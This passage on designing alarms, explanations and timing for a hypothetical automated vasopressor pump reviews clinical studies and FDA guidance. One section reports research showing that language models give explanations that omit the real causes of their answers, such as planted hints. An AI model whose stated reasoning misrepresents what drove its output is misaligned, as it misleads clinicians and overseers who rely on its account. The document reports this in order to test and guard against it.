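The invented pump shares its arterial signal with the patient monitor, so one event can set off alarms on both. If the arterial line disconnects at 02:14, the monitor reads 2 mmHg and sounds an alarm for extremely low pressure, while the pump rejects the same reading and sounds an alarm for no valid arterial pressure. The nurse then has to reconcile a message suggesting that the patient is dying with one suggesting that a cable may be loose, while both alarms are sounding.

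A pump and a monitor can also disagree because of their settings. At a pressure of 62 mmHg, a pump that warns whenever the pressure is more than 5 mmHg below target would sound an alarm, while a monitor with a lower limit of 60 would stay silent. A nurse could reasonably trust the monitor and silence the pump.

Duplicate alarms are more common than contradictory ones and easier to overlook as a problem, because each alarm is correct. But the second alarm adds noise and takes another few seconds to silence. The IEC classes an alarm about something the operator already knows as nonactionable, and considers such alarms harmful to staff performance and patient safety.

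To avoid this, the designer can have only one device sound the alarm for each event, while the other device only displays information. The device that sounds the alarm should normally be the one that can detect the event in every mode and has the information the nurse will need.

| Event | Device that sounds | What the other device shows |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Monitor, because it works whichever mode the pump is in | Pump: present rate and room below maximum |
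| Heart stops | Monitor, from the heart's electrical activity | Pump: rate fixed |
| Arterial signal lost in Automatic | Pump, because the loop has also ended | Monitor: no valid pressure |
| Arterial signal lost in Manual | Monitor | Pump: no change in rate |
| Rate rising or at maximum | Pump | Monitor: pump warning beside the pressure |
| Syringe emptying | Pump | Monitor: minutes left |

The lost signal is the riskiest row because the mode determines which device should sound the alarm. If the monitor wrongly registers the pump as being in Automatic, both devices could stay silent. The monitor should therefore stay silent only after the pump has confirmed that its own alarm is sounding. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within a few seconds, both devices should sound the alarm, since a duplicate is only annoying and a missed alarm could kill the patient.

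Under IEC's rules for such connections, each part of a *distributed alarm system* has to confirm that the alarm reached the next one, and a broken link has to raise its own alarm. Every device that sounds the alarm has to identify where the alarm came from. A system that passes on information without confirming delivery, such as a one-way pager, is also allowed, but its remote displays need a warning that staff must not rely on them for alarms. The invented pump could use a pager to notify a physician of a rising rate, but not as the only way to notify a nurse that the drug has stopped.

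Sending all alarms through the monitor would give staff one place to look, but the monitor may then hide some of them. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2016) describes how Philips monitors hold back a lower-priority alarm while a more serious one is active, though the system still records it. This keeps the sound simple, but if a bleeding patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm just as the pump reaches its maximum rate, the rhythm alarm could hide the pump message that explains the rhythm. Pump alarms that are held back should stay visible as text next to the blood pressure, and should sound as soon as the more serious alarm ends if the problem remains.

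The hospital also has to set the monitor's alarm limit to suit the pump's target. If a physician lowers the target from 70 to 60 mmHg and nobody changes the monitor's limit of 60, the alarm will sound each time the pressure dips slightly below the target, even though the pump is working correctly. The pump could display a prompt whenever someone changes the target, such as "TARGET 60. MONITOR ALARM IS ALSO 60. CHANGE TO 55?" The nurse should have to confirm the new limit, because a lower limit also gives less warning when the patient really is getting worse.

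## Explaining why the device acted

A nurse who answers an alarm or notices a new number on the screen may still not know why the device changed the treatment. Suppose the invented pump raises the norepinephrine from 12 to 14 mL/h at 03:10. The nurse may want to know why the rate went up, how likely the new rate is to work, or whether the pump is unreliable for a patient like this one. A falling pressure is a reason to look for the cause in the patient. Low confidence that the new rate will work is a reason to check again sooner. If the patient is unlike those the manufacturer tested the pump on, Manual mode may be safer.

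A device can correctly report why it acted even when the measurement it acted on is wrong. Suppose the pressure transducer is positioned too high, the reverse of the earlier example, and reads about 7 mmHg too low. The pump would then raise the rate for the reason shown on its screen, a pressure of 62 mmHg, although the true pressure is about 69 and the patient needs no more drug. Showing the reason still helps, because the nurse can see which number to check.

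### Reasons that come straight from the calculation

With a simple controller, the reason for a dose change is already in the arithmetic. Suppose the pressure was on target at 03:00 and fell steadily from 70 to 62 mmHg over ten minutes. The gap $e$ between target and pressure grew from 0 to 8 mmHg, so it averaged 4, and the accumulated error is 4 × 10 = 40 mmHg-minutes. With the constants used earlier for the pump, and no derivative term, the change in rate is

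$$\Delta u = K_p\,\Delta e + K_i \int e\,dt = 0.2 \times 8 + 0.01 \times 40 = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 \text{ mL/h}$$

Most of the increase therefore comes from the present gap, and a fifth of it from how long the gap has lasted. A nurse doesn't need this breakdown. The message "RATE 12 → 14. PRESSURE 62, TARGET 70, FALLING FOR 10 MIN" is enough, and it is accurate because the same numbers set the dose. The message also has to include any limit that changed the result. If the formula gave an increase of 5 mL/h and a safety limit allowed only 2, the low pressure explains only part of what the pump did.

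A controller that uses a mathematical model of the drug's effect can also show its forecast, for example "58 IN 5 MIN AT OLD RATE, 68 AT NEW RATE". The model may be wrong about the patient, but the forecast still accurately explains why the rate changed. The nurse can also check the forecast by seeing whether the pressure is near 68 five minutes later.

None of this works for a controller that learns its rules from data. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the formula with a neural network with 40 inputs, trained on thousands of patients' records. Engineers could print every multiplication behind the new rate, but there would be tens of thousands, and nobody could tell from the list why the rate changed. The usual solution is a second program that produces a simpler account of what the network did. Because that account is an approximation, it can misstate why the network chose a correct dose,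 or make a wrong dose seem sensible.

Engineers call the agreement between the simple account and the real model *fidelity*. If a set of simple rules gives the same dose change as the network 95% of the time, a pump that makes 360 changes an hour would display about 18 wrong explanations an hour. These errors would probably be more common with unusual patients, for whom simple rules fit worst and the nurse most needs a good explanation.

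### Six forms of explanation

The table shows how a learned version of the invented pump might explain the increase from 12 to 14 mL/h. All the values are made up.

| Form | What it gives the clinician | Text for this increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | The data the device had when it acted | Used: pressure, heart rate, lactate from 01:40. Missing: urine output |
| Feature importance | How much each input influenced the result | Pressure 60%, heart rate 25%, lactate 15% |
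| Approximate rule | A simple rule that roughly matches the model | If pressure is below 65 and falling, raise the rate by about 2 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the result | With a pressure of 67, the rate would have stayed at 12 |
| Output certainty | How likely the result is to be right | 80% chance of reaching 65–75 mmHg within 10 minutes |
| Warning of unusual input | A value far from those the model learned from | Lactate 14 is higher than in almost all training patients |

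The first four forms explain why the device acted, the fifth covers confidence, and the last describes when the device is unreliable. A list of inputs also helps clinicians judge reliability, because a missing or old value is a good reason to trust the result less.

Feature importance looks precise, but it can hide how the inputs work together. Suppose the network adds 2 mL/h only when the pressure is low *and* the lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, is rising. Either sign alone changes nothing. A common method, the Shapley value, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. For the pressure,

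$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 - 0) = 1 \text{ mL/h}$$

Lactate gets the same score, so the screen shows two equal bars. A nurse could reasonably conclude that treating either problem would halve the increase, when treating either one would remove the whole increase.

Counterfactuals avoid this because they describe what would have happened with a different input, and engineers can check one by running the network again with that input. But the changed input may not describe a realistic patient. If a real patient's pressure had been 67, the heart rate would probably have been different too.

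A certainty figure means little unless it refers to a specific event. "80% certain" could mean that the network's calculation is stable, that an expert would choose the same dose, or that the pressure will recover. The version in the table can be tested, because about 80 of every 100 increases marked 80% should bring the pressure into the range. If only 60 do, the figure is misleading, however carefully the designer presents it.

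Even if the percentage is accurate for patients like those in the data, it may be wrong for a very different patient. The network may produce a high figure because it was never corrected on similar cases, so the screen needs a separate warning of unusual input. That warning has to check values in combination, because a blood pressure of 62 and a heart rate of 50 are each common in intensive care but may be rare together.

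### The Dresden study of ventilator advice

Few researchers have asked intensive care staff which of these forms of explanation they want. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues asked staff at the university hospital in Dresden for *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026). The explanations are for software, part of the EU-funded IntelliLung project, that will recommend ventilator settings on a tablet beside the patient's ventilator.

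In an earlier questionnaire, future users had chosen five forms of explanation from 17 mock-ups, which Jung and colleagues then arranged on two screens. The main screen showed how certain the output was, using a traffic light and a percentage, and warned when an input value was highly unusual. A second screen, one press away, showed the inputs used, the feature importance and the approximate rules. Four resident physicians and four experienced nurses then discussed the mock-ups in separate groups and rated the forms of explanation on the second screen.

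Both groups liked the first level. For the second, the physicians chose the most detailed list of inputs, which showed every value and when it was measured, while the nurses chose the shortest. "More is less," one nurse wrote. Both groups could read the chart of feature importance correctly, but the nurses didn't expect to use it, and one physician asked what anyone should do because of it.

The nurses and physicians also disagreed about the warning. The nurses wanted to see the exact value that had triggered it, acknowledge it and correct a wrong input by hand. When there was nothing to report, they wanted the space left empty, while the physicians preferred the text "No Input Warning". The difference matters because an empty space could also mean that the check has failed. The physicians suggested the name "input warning" because clinicians use "outlier" to mean a patient with abnormal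 results.

All four physicians rejected the approximate rules. They feared that the rules would make the model look simpler than it is, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn medical rules that nobody had validated. A note explaining that the rules were approximate would take up more of the screen. Three of the physicians had rated the rules as easy to understand, and the fourth gave no rating. An explanation that is easy to follow but only roughly true is probably more dangerous than a confusing one, since people are more likely to believe it. Because of the physicians' objections, the researchers never showed the rules to the nurses.

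The study is too small to prove much. If all four members of a random sample agree, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all physicians who would agree runs from $0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40$ to 1, so most physicians could still disagree. The uncertainty is even greater here because the physicians came from one research group that was involved in the project, and they discussed each form together before rating it. The nurses were new to the project and saw a slightly different presentation. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect familiarity with AI as much as profession, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge.

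The study was *formative*, meaning it aimed to improve an early design, and it was useful for that. Its most practical advice is not to put important safety information only on the second level, because nurses probably won't open it. On the invented pump, a warning that the lactate is outside the range of the training data would belong beside the infusion rate, and the list of all 40 inputs could go behind a button.

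### Do explanations improve decisions?

A useful explanation should help people accept good output and reject bad output. Trust is a poor measure of whether it does, because an explanation that makes people trust all output more will also lead them to accept more errors. A fair test of an explanation has to include cases in which the device is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*). In an online survey, 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to find pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced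 the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat maps could have exposed the bias, because they marked parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The image models and heat maps date from 2022 and are now outdated, but the clinicians' difficulty in spotting a bad reason is less likely to have changed.

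A simulation in London was closer to the invented pump because it involved doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. In a mock intensive care unit, 38 physicians each assessed six patients, represented by a mannequin, and prescribed doses for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation with an explanation and could revise their own dose. They also decided whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

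The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations compared with 700 for safe advice, but they didn't look significantly more at the explanation. They also didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor much more. They probably recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient.

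These results are encouraging about physicians and discouraging about explanations, but both conclusions have limits. The experiment varied whether the advice was safe, not whether it came with an explanation, so we don't know how the physicians would have done without one. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a dose that is 30% too high would be harder to notice. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the software prospectively on patients, which may have made them more suspicious of it than a nurse would be of a pump that has worked for months. If they stopped 29% of safe changes on a real closed-loop device, they would interrupt a lot of correct treatment.

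In a related London study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care physicians saw four types of explanation. They did not pay appreciably more attention to any of them when the AI's advice was unsafe. How much they looked at an explanation also did not match how useful they said it was. Jung and colleagues cite this study as a reason to be cautious about opinions like those they collected in Dresden.

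Later work suggests that the form of an explanation affects how much it helps. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a *local* explanation, which marked the suspicious area on the image, and others saw a *global* one, which compared the image with similar past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations made good advice more useful, but neither kind protected physicians much against bad advice.

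Experiments with newer AI have found the same weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan written recommendations from a language model for six cases. Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnosis, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, even though all of the physicians had been trained in AI. The study didn't isolate the effect of explanations, but it suggests that neither written advice nor general AI training reliably prompts people to catch a mistake.

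Explanations therefore seem to help people a little when the device is right but to give them little protection when it is wrong. In all these experiments, participants were making a decision when they saw the explanation. A nurse supervising a closed-loop pump sees it after the dose has changed, if at all, and no comparable experiment has tested that situation. On present evidence, manufacturers shouldn't rely on explanations alone to prevent a wrong dose. They also need safeguards such as dose limits, alarms and an independent cuff measurement, because these work even if nobody reads the explanation.

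### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model could turn the pump's data into a fluent sentence such as "I raised the dose because the pressure was falling and the lactate suggested poor circulation." If the same model had chosen the dose, the sentence might have little to do with how it did so, because a language model produces an explanation by generating likely text, which is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind its earlier output.

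Researchers can test whether an explanation gives the real reason for an answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations of these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

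In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put a hint in the question and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but a manufacturer can run the same test on any current model.

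*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) altered individual facts in medical exam questions and measured how much each change affected a model's answer. In some cases, the model's explanation was misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. For a clinician, a misleading explanation is worse than none, because it could direct attention to the wrong sign in the patient.

The same kind of test would work on a version of the invented pump with a learned controller. If the screen gives heart rate as the reason for an increase, engineers can replay the case with a normal heart rate and see whether the increase disappears. A language model that only rewords the controller's log is a smaller risk, since software can check each number in the sentence against the log. But a nurse doesn't need varied wording, and a fixed template can report the log with no risk of inventing details.

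Regulators have little experience with such products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had listed about 1,450 authorised AI devices by June 2026, and none appeared to use generative AI, the kind that writes text. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate generative devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that one of the risks listed in the agency's discussion paper is invented output that looks authentic to users.

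### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

*CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Tazbaz, 2024) announced principles that the FDA had agreed with the Canadian and British regulators. They define *transparency* as how clearly the relevant audiences receive appropriate information about a device. This includes the device's *logic*, which the FDA describes as how the device reached a result or the basis for it, but only "when available". The regulators thus accept that some devices can't provide a reason for their results.

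The FDA gave more detailed advice in January 2025 in its draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft asks manufacturers to show the agency what information users receive, when they receive it and how the device presents it. They can do this with drawings, sample output or a video of the device in use. The draft also has a long list of what to include in the *labelling*, which covers the instructions for use. Much of that list matches what clinicians want to know.

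| What the clinician wants to know | What the draft asks the labelling to describe |
|---|---|
| The reason for an action | The inputs, the meaning of the output, the general design of the model and any charts that add context |
| The confidence behind it | Measured performance with confidence intervals, including results for important groups of patients |
| When the device is unreliable | Known limitations, such as a condition that was rare in the training data, and the effect of losing an input |

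Labelling describes the device in general. A manual can report that the hypothetical pump brings the pressure into range after 80% of increases, but it cannot give the likelihood for a particular patient on a particular night. The draft encourages manufacturers to show important information on screen while the device is in use, but lets them decide whether to explain individual actions there.

The FDA also warns in its draft that poorly designed explanation tools could "significantly mislead users", and it wants manufacturers to test them with the people who will use them. It adds that informing users of a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control that risk. Both warnings fit the experimental evidence. The draft is less convincing where it mentions that transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, because willingness isn't evidence of better decisions.

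The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. The agency has since moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers can use the draft to see what the agency is likely to ask, but the details may change.

An explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates software that only gives advice, because one legal condition for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA eased its reading of this condition in guidance from January 2026. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that a summary of the software's general approach is now enough if the intended clinician can understand the basis of the recommendation from it. Urgent decisions still count against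 exemption, because a clinician with little time is more likely to accept the advice unchecked. The invented pump could not qualify, because it delivers the drug itself. The maker of a separate program that only recommended norepinephrine rates might seek exemption, and would then have a commercial reason to add an explanation whether or not it helped clinicians choose a better dose.

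## Choosing when to explain

An explanation also has to reach the clinician while it can still affect what they do. When the hypothetical pump raises the norepinephrine from 12 to 14 mL/h at 03:10, it could give the reason just before the change, during it, when the nurse presses a "WHY?" button, or in a summary at the end of the shift. The timing affects what the nurse can do about the change, even if the wording is the same.

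### Four moments

| Moment | What the clinician can still change | What it interrupts | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Whether it happens | The clinician's work, and the treatment if the device waits for an answer | Rare actions that are hard to undo and can wait |
| As the device acts | Whether the action continues | The clinician's work | Urgent or unusual actions that someone can reverse |
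| On request | The present settings | Nothing until the clinician asks | Small, frequent actions |
| Afterwards, in a log or at handover | Later treatment, such as the target or the limits | The handover, if the summary is long | Slow trends, and the review of an emergency |

A clinician can prevent an action entirely only by stopping it before it happens, which requires someone to be at the pump. But norepinephrine acts with a delay, so a nurse who immediately reads the reason for a change and reverses it within a minute prevents most of its effect. A dose of propofol injected in a few seconds doesn't leave time for this.

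An explanation on request interrupts nobody, but the nurse has to suspect something before asking. The pump also has to store the reason for each action when it acts. Suppose the nurse presses "WHY?" at 03:40, when the pressure is back at 70 mmHg. If the pump uses the current pressure to explain its 03:10 increase, the increase will look like a mistake.

A log helps the next nurse decide whether to look for a cause or ask for a new target. At 360 changes an hour, a 12-hour shift could produce 4,320 entries, so the handover needs a summary such as "RATE 8 → 14 SINCE 19:00. MOST OF THE RISE AFTER 03:00." This recommendation is based on reasoning, because the timing experiments described below only test explanations given around a single decision or action.

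### AI advice before or after the clinician's own view

Most of the clinical evidence on timing comes from software that gives advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional decision first, then saw the output and could revise.

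| Measure | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reported when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows on correctness cover only findings on which experts usually agree. The radiologists who committed first were less swayed by wrong advice but also made less use of good advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Committing first didn't noticeably lengthen the work, which took about 190 seconds an image on average in both groups. It also made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed the AI's flags for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because they looked harder at those findings anyway.

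Whether it is better to show the advice first therefore depends on how often the advice is right. If $a$ is the share of correct advice, showing it first gains 2 points of accuracy when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it pays when

$$2a > 4(1-a), \quad \text{that is, when } a > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

These percentages come from so few radiologists that the two-thirds threshold is only a rough estimate. The threshold would also be higher if following bad advice did more harm than ignoring good advice. But the calculation explains why a very accurate AI can look better when people see its advice first, even though it then also misleads them more.

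*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American physicians, fits this pattern. The physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after consulting it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it was mostly a good strategy. The researchers didn't plant errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad.

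Asking people to commit to an answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes them think before they can accept an answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this also helped protect student teachers from misleading advice, but warns that people may cling to their first answer when the advice is right. The protection is also incomplete. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had already made a correct diagnosis occasionally dropped it for the AI's wrong one.

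Having clinicians commit to an answer first can also bias the software's advice. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that the physicians' answers were influencing their AI, although they had told it to analyse each case independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. When the models received a clinician's view that left out the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of model matters. A safer design is to have the software finalise its answer before it receives the clinician's, because the clinician may otherwise mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent second opinion.

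### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines how time pressure affects pathology experts' use of AI advice. In the study, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. They had a time limit for half the images. In about 7% of cases, experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing incorrect AI advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger. Experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they had to hurry, though still slightly less than their own earlier estimate.

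*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the order of advice directly, but with members of the public who solved logic puzzles about medicines for imaginary aliens. In the second experiment, with 316 people, participants under time pressure were faster when the AI's recommendation came first, but they also followed wrong recommendations more often. The researchers didn't see this pattern without time pressure. Giving advice first therefore seems to save time partly because people think less for themselves. It may be worthwhile when the advice is nearly always right and the patient can't wait, but it is a poor way to catch errors.

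### A simulated crisis in the operating theatre

Advice that clinicians request can also affect how they handle an emergency. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) put 14 teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse, through a full-scale simulation of malignant hyperthermia. This rare and quickly fatal reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs has early signs that fit many other conditions. Treatment starts with stopping the drug that triggered the reaction.

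Seven teams had a touchscreen above the patient. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen displayed the symptoms of that diagnosis, marked those already present and listed six alternative diagnoses. The system was a prototype, and a researcher in another room secretly updated the symptoms by hand.

Teams with the screen checked symptoms more thoroughly and discussed alternatives aloud. All seven ordered a blood gas test, which some of the other teams skipped. Nurses joined in the reasoning more and reported a lower workload. But the teams reached a final diagnosis no faster, taking 545 seconds on average compared with 519 without the screen. They also tended to be later in taking protective steps such as turning off the anaesthetic gas, because they wanted to be sure of the diagnosis first. Several teams without the screen acted on a hunch that was right in this scenario.

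The study is small, each team used the system once, and the finding about protective steps comes from the researchers' analysis of video rather than a timed comparison. In a different crisis, a quick guess might have done harm. Still, the study shows that people can spend time on an explanation that they should spend on the patient, a problem that a test of diagnostic accuracy would miss. Wolf and colleagues suggest displaying harmless, useful actions next to the symptoms. On the invented pump, a nurse who presses "WHY?" while the pressure is falling should see "CHECK PATIENT. MEASURE CUFF PRESSURE." above the reason for the last dose.

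### Explanations before and after a car acts

In all these studies, a person makes the decision. The closest comparison for devices that act by themselves comes from driving. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that made unexpected but sensible manoeuvres, such as changing lanes around a stopped truck. On different drives, the car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand or within a second afterwards, asked permission, or gave no explanation.

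People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand, and they preferred this to getting no explanation or being asked for permission. They rated the car that asked for permission as less intelligent than the one that announced its plan. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly. Explaining afterwards didn't clearly raise trust, though Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt they understood a request to take over better when it was explained after the event.

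The comparison is too weak to show that the pump should always announce its changes. The study is better evidence that people dislike surprises than that an early explanation makes them safer. Du and colleagues measured attitudes, the participants never took control, and every manoeuvre was reasonable, so nobody had a mistake to catch. The participants also sat in the car throughout and heard three explanations per drive, while a nurse may be at another bed and the pump may act hundreds of times an hour. A car's manoeuvre is over in seconds, whereas a drug keeps working for minutes.

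### The FDA's position on time-critical decisions

The legal exemption for advisory software, described earlier, depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review and because automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

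In the FDA's examples, software that analyses a patient's records and sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few test results may escape enforcement, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still doesn't define "time-critical", so companies have to guess how cases in between will be treated.

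A separate program that recommended norepinephrine rates would therefore be unlikely to be exempt, however good its explanations were. Besides the urgency, the program would analyse a continuous pressure signal, which alone would make it a device.

The guidance covers which software the FDA regulates, not how a regulated device should explain itself, but its reasoning also applies to the pump. The experiments under time pressure partly support that reasoning. Rosbach and colleagues found larger errors but not more frequent ones, so "automation bias increases" is a little too simple. Either kind of increase is a reason not to rely on a hurried clinician to catch a wrong dose. In an emergency, the screen has room for one line about what is happening and what to do. Staff need to learn beforehand how the controller behaves, and they can study the full reason for each dose afterward.

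### A rule for the invented pump

A designer can choose the moment by asking how fast harm develops, how easily someone can reverse the action and how often it happens.

| Action | Clinicians can respond before harm develops | Harm would come first |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Explain beforehand and wait for an answer | Have a clinician agree the conditions and limits in advance, then act and explain at once |
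| Easy to reverse, rare | Act and show a short reason | Act, sound an alarm and show a short reason |
| Easy to reverse, frequent | Explain on request and in the log | Explain on request and in the log, with an alarm if the changes add up |

Waiting for an answer has a price, which the designer can estimate. Let $q$ be the chance that the planned action is wrong, $r$ the chance that someone stops a wrong action in time, $H_w$ the harm a wrong action would do, and $H_d$ the harm of delaying a right one. Waiting is worthwhile if

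$$q\,r\,H_w > (1-q)\,H_d$$

**A small routine adjustment.** The pressure dips to 69 mmHg and the pump raises the rate from 12.0 to 12.2 mL/h. The change is easy to reverse, and the pump may make hundreds like it in an hour. The pump should not show a message, but it should store the reason so that the nurse can look it up. The danger is that many small rises add up, and the alarm for a rate that has doubled in half an hour covers that.

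The pump described earlier needs confirmation to exceed its preset limit of 18 mL/h. Suppose 5% of such rises are wrong, a nurse would stop half of those, and each would otherwise cause 20 minutes of excessive pressure. Waiting for confirmation then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes of excessive pressure per rise. If waiting also leaves the pressure low for three minutes whenever the rise is right, it adds an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 minutes of low pressure. If a minute of high pressure is as harmful as a minute of low pressure, waiting does more harm than good.

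The pump can avoid most of this problem by requesting approval earlier. In the slow bleed, the rate was 16 mL/h at 14:50 and climbing by 12 mL/h each hour, so the pump could display "RATE WILL PASS 18 IN ABOUT 10 MIN. NEED RISING SINCE 14:00. CHECK PATIENT. ALLOW?" The nurse would have ten minutes to check the patient while the pressure was still at 70. If nobody answered, the pump could continue past 18 and sound an alarm, since the nurse could still lower the rate. In a sudden collapse there is no time to wait for approval, so the pump should raise the rate as needed, up to its maximum, and give the reason with the alarm.

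Suppose the pump's software suggests lowering the blood pressure target from 70 to 65 mmHg because the patient has needed a high dose for six hours. This change should be grouped with actions that are hard to reverse because, although a physician can reset the target with a few key presses, a wrong target affects every dose until someone notices. Such suggestions are also rare and can wait for the physician's next visit.

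This is the best place on the pump for a commit-first design. The software calculates and stores its suggestion, then displays the question "WHAT TARGET FOR THE NEXT 12 HOURS?" It shows its own figure and the reason only after the physician answers. The physician may well ignore the suggestion, as the radiologists in Fogliato's study usually did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason when a clinician disagrees with the AI on a critical finding, and the pump could prompt for one when the two targets differ by 5 mmHg or more. A one-sentence reason would also let the night nurse see why the target is still 70.

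## Testing whether clinicians understand the device and can respond

The invented pump's labels, alarms and time limits depend on predictions about how nurses will behave. Some of those predictions will be wrong, and they are easiest to correct before anyone has written the software. Testing therefore usually starts with drawings, then uses the finished device with a simulated patient, and moves to the clinic for whatever a simulation can't reproduce.

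### From drawings to the clinic

In an early *walkthrough*, a researcher shows a nurse drawings of the screens and asks what the device is doing and what it will do next. Five or six nurses may be enough to reveal that a label such as "HOLD" is misleading, even though it passed the formal check. But a walkthrough can't measure how quickly a nurse would notice a change of mode, because the researcher has just pointed to the screen.

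Measuring that requires the real device. The FDA describes *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, which connects the device to a computer model of the patient. For the hypothetical pump, an instrument would measure how fast fluid leaves the syringe and send that rate to the model. The model would calculate the patient's blood pressure, and a signal generator would send the pump the signal an arterial line would produce at that pressure. If a nurse set the wrong rate, the simulated patient's blood pressure would change accordingly.

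The test equipment adds its own delays, which the FDA recommends that manufacturers measure and allow for. The choice of patient model probably matters more. The agency expects the test model to differ from the one the engineers used to design the controller, for example by covering a broader range of responses. A design model might include only norepinephrine, but in a test a nurse may give fluid, inject phenylephrine or take a cuff reading, and the simulated patient has to respond plausibly each time. Reusing the design model would also make the pump seem to work better than it does, because the controller and the simulated patient would be based on the same mistaken assumptions.

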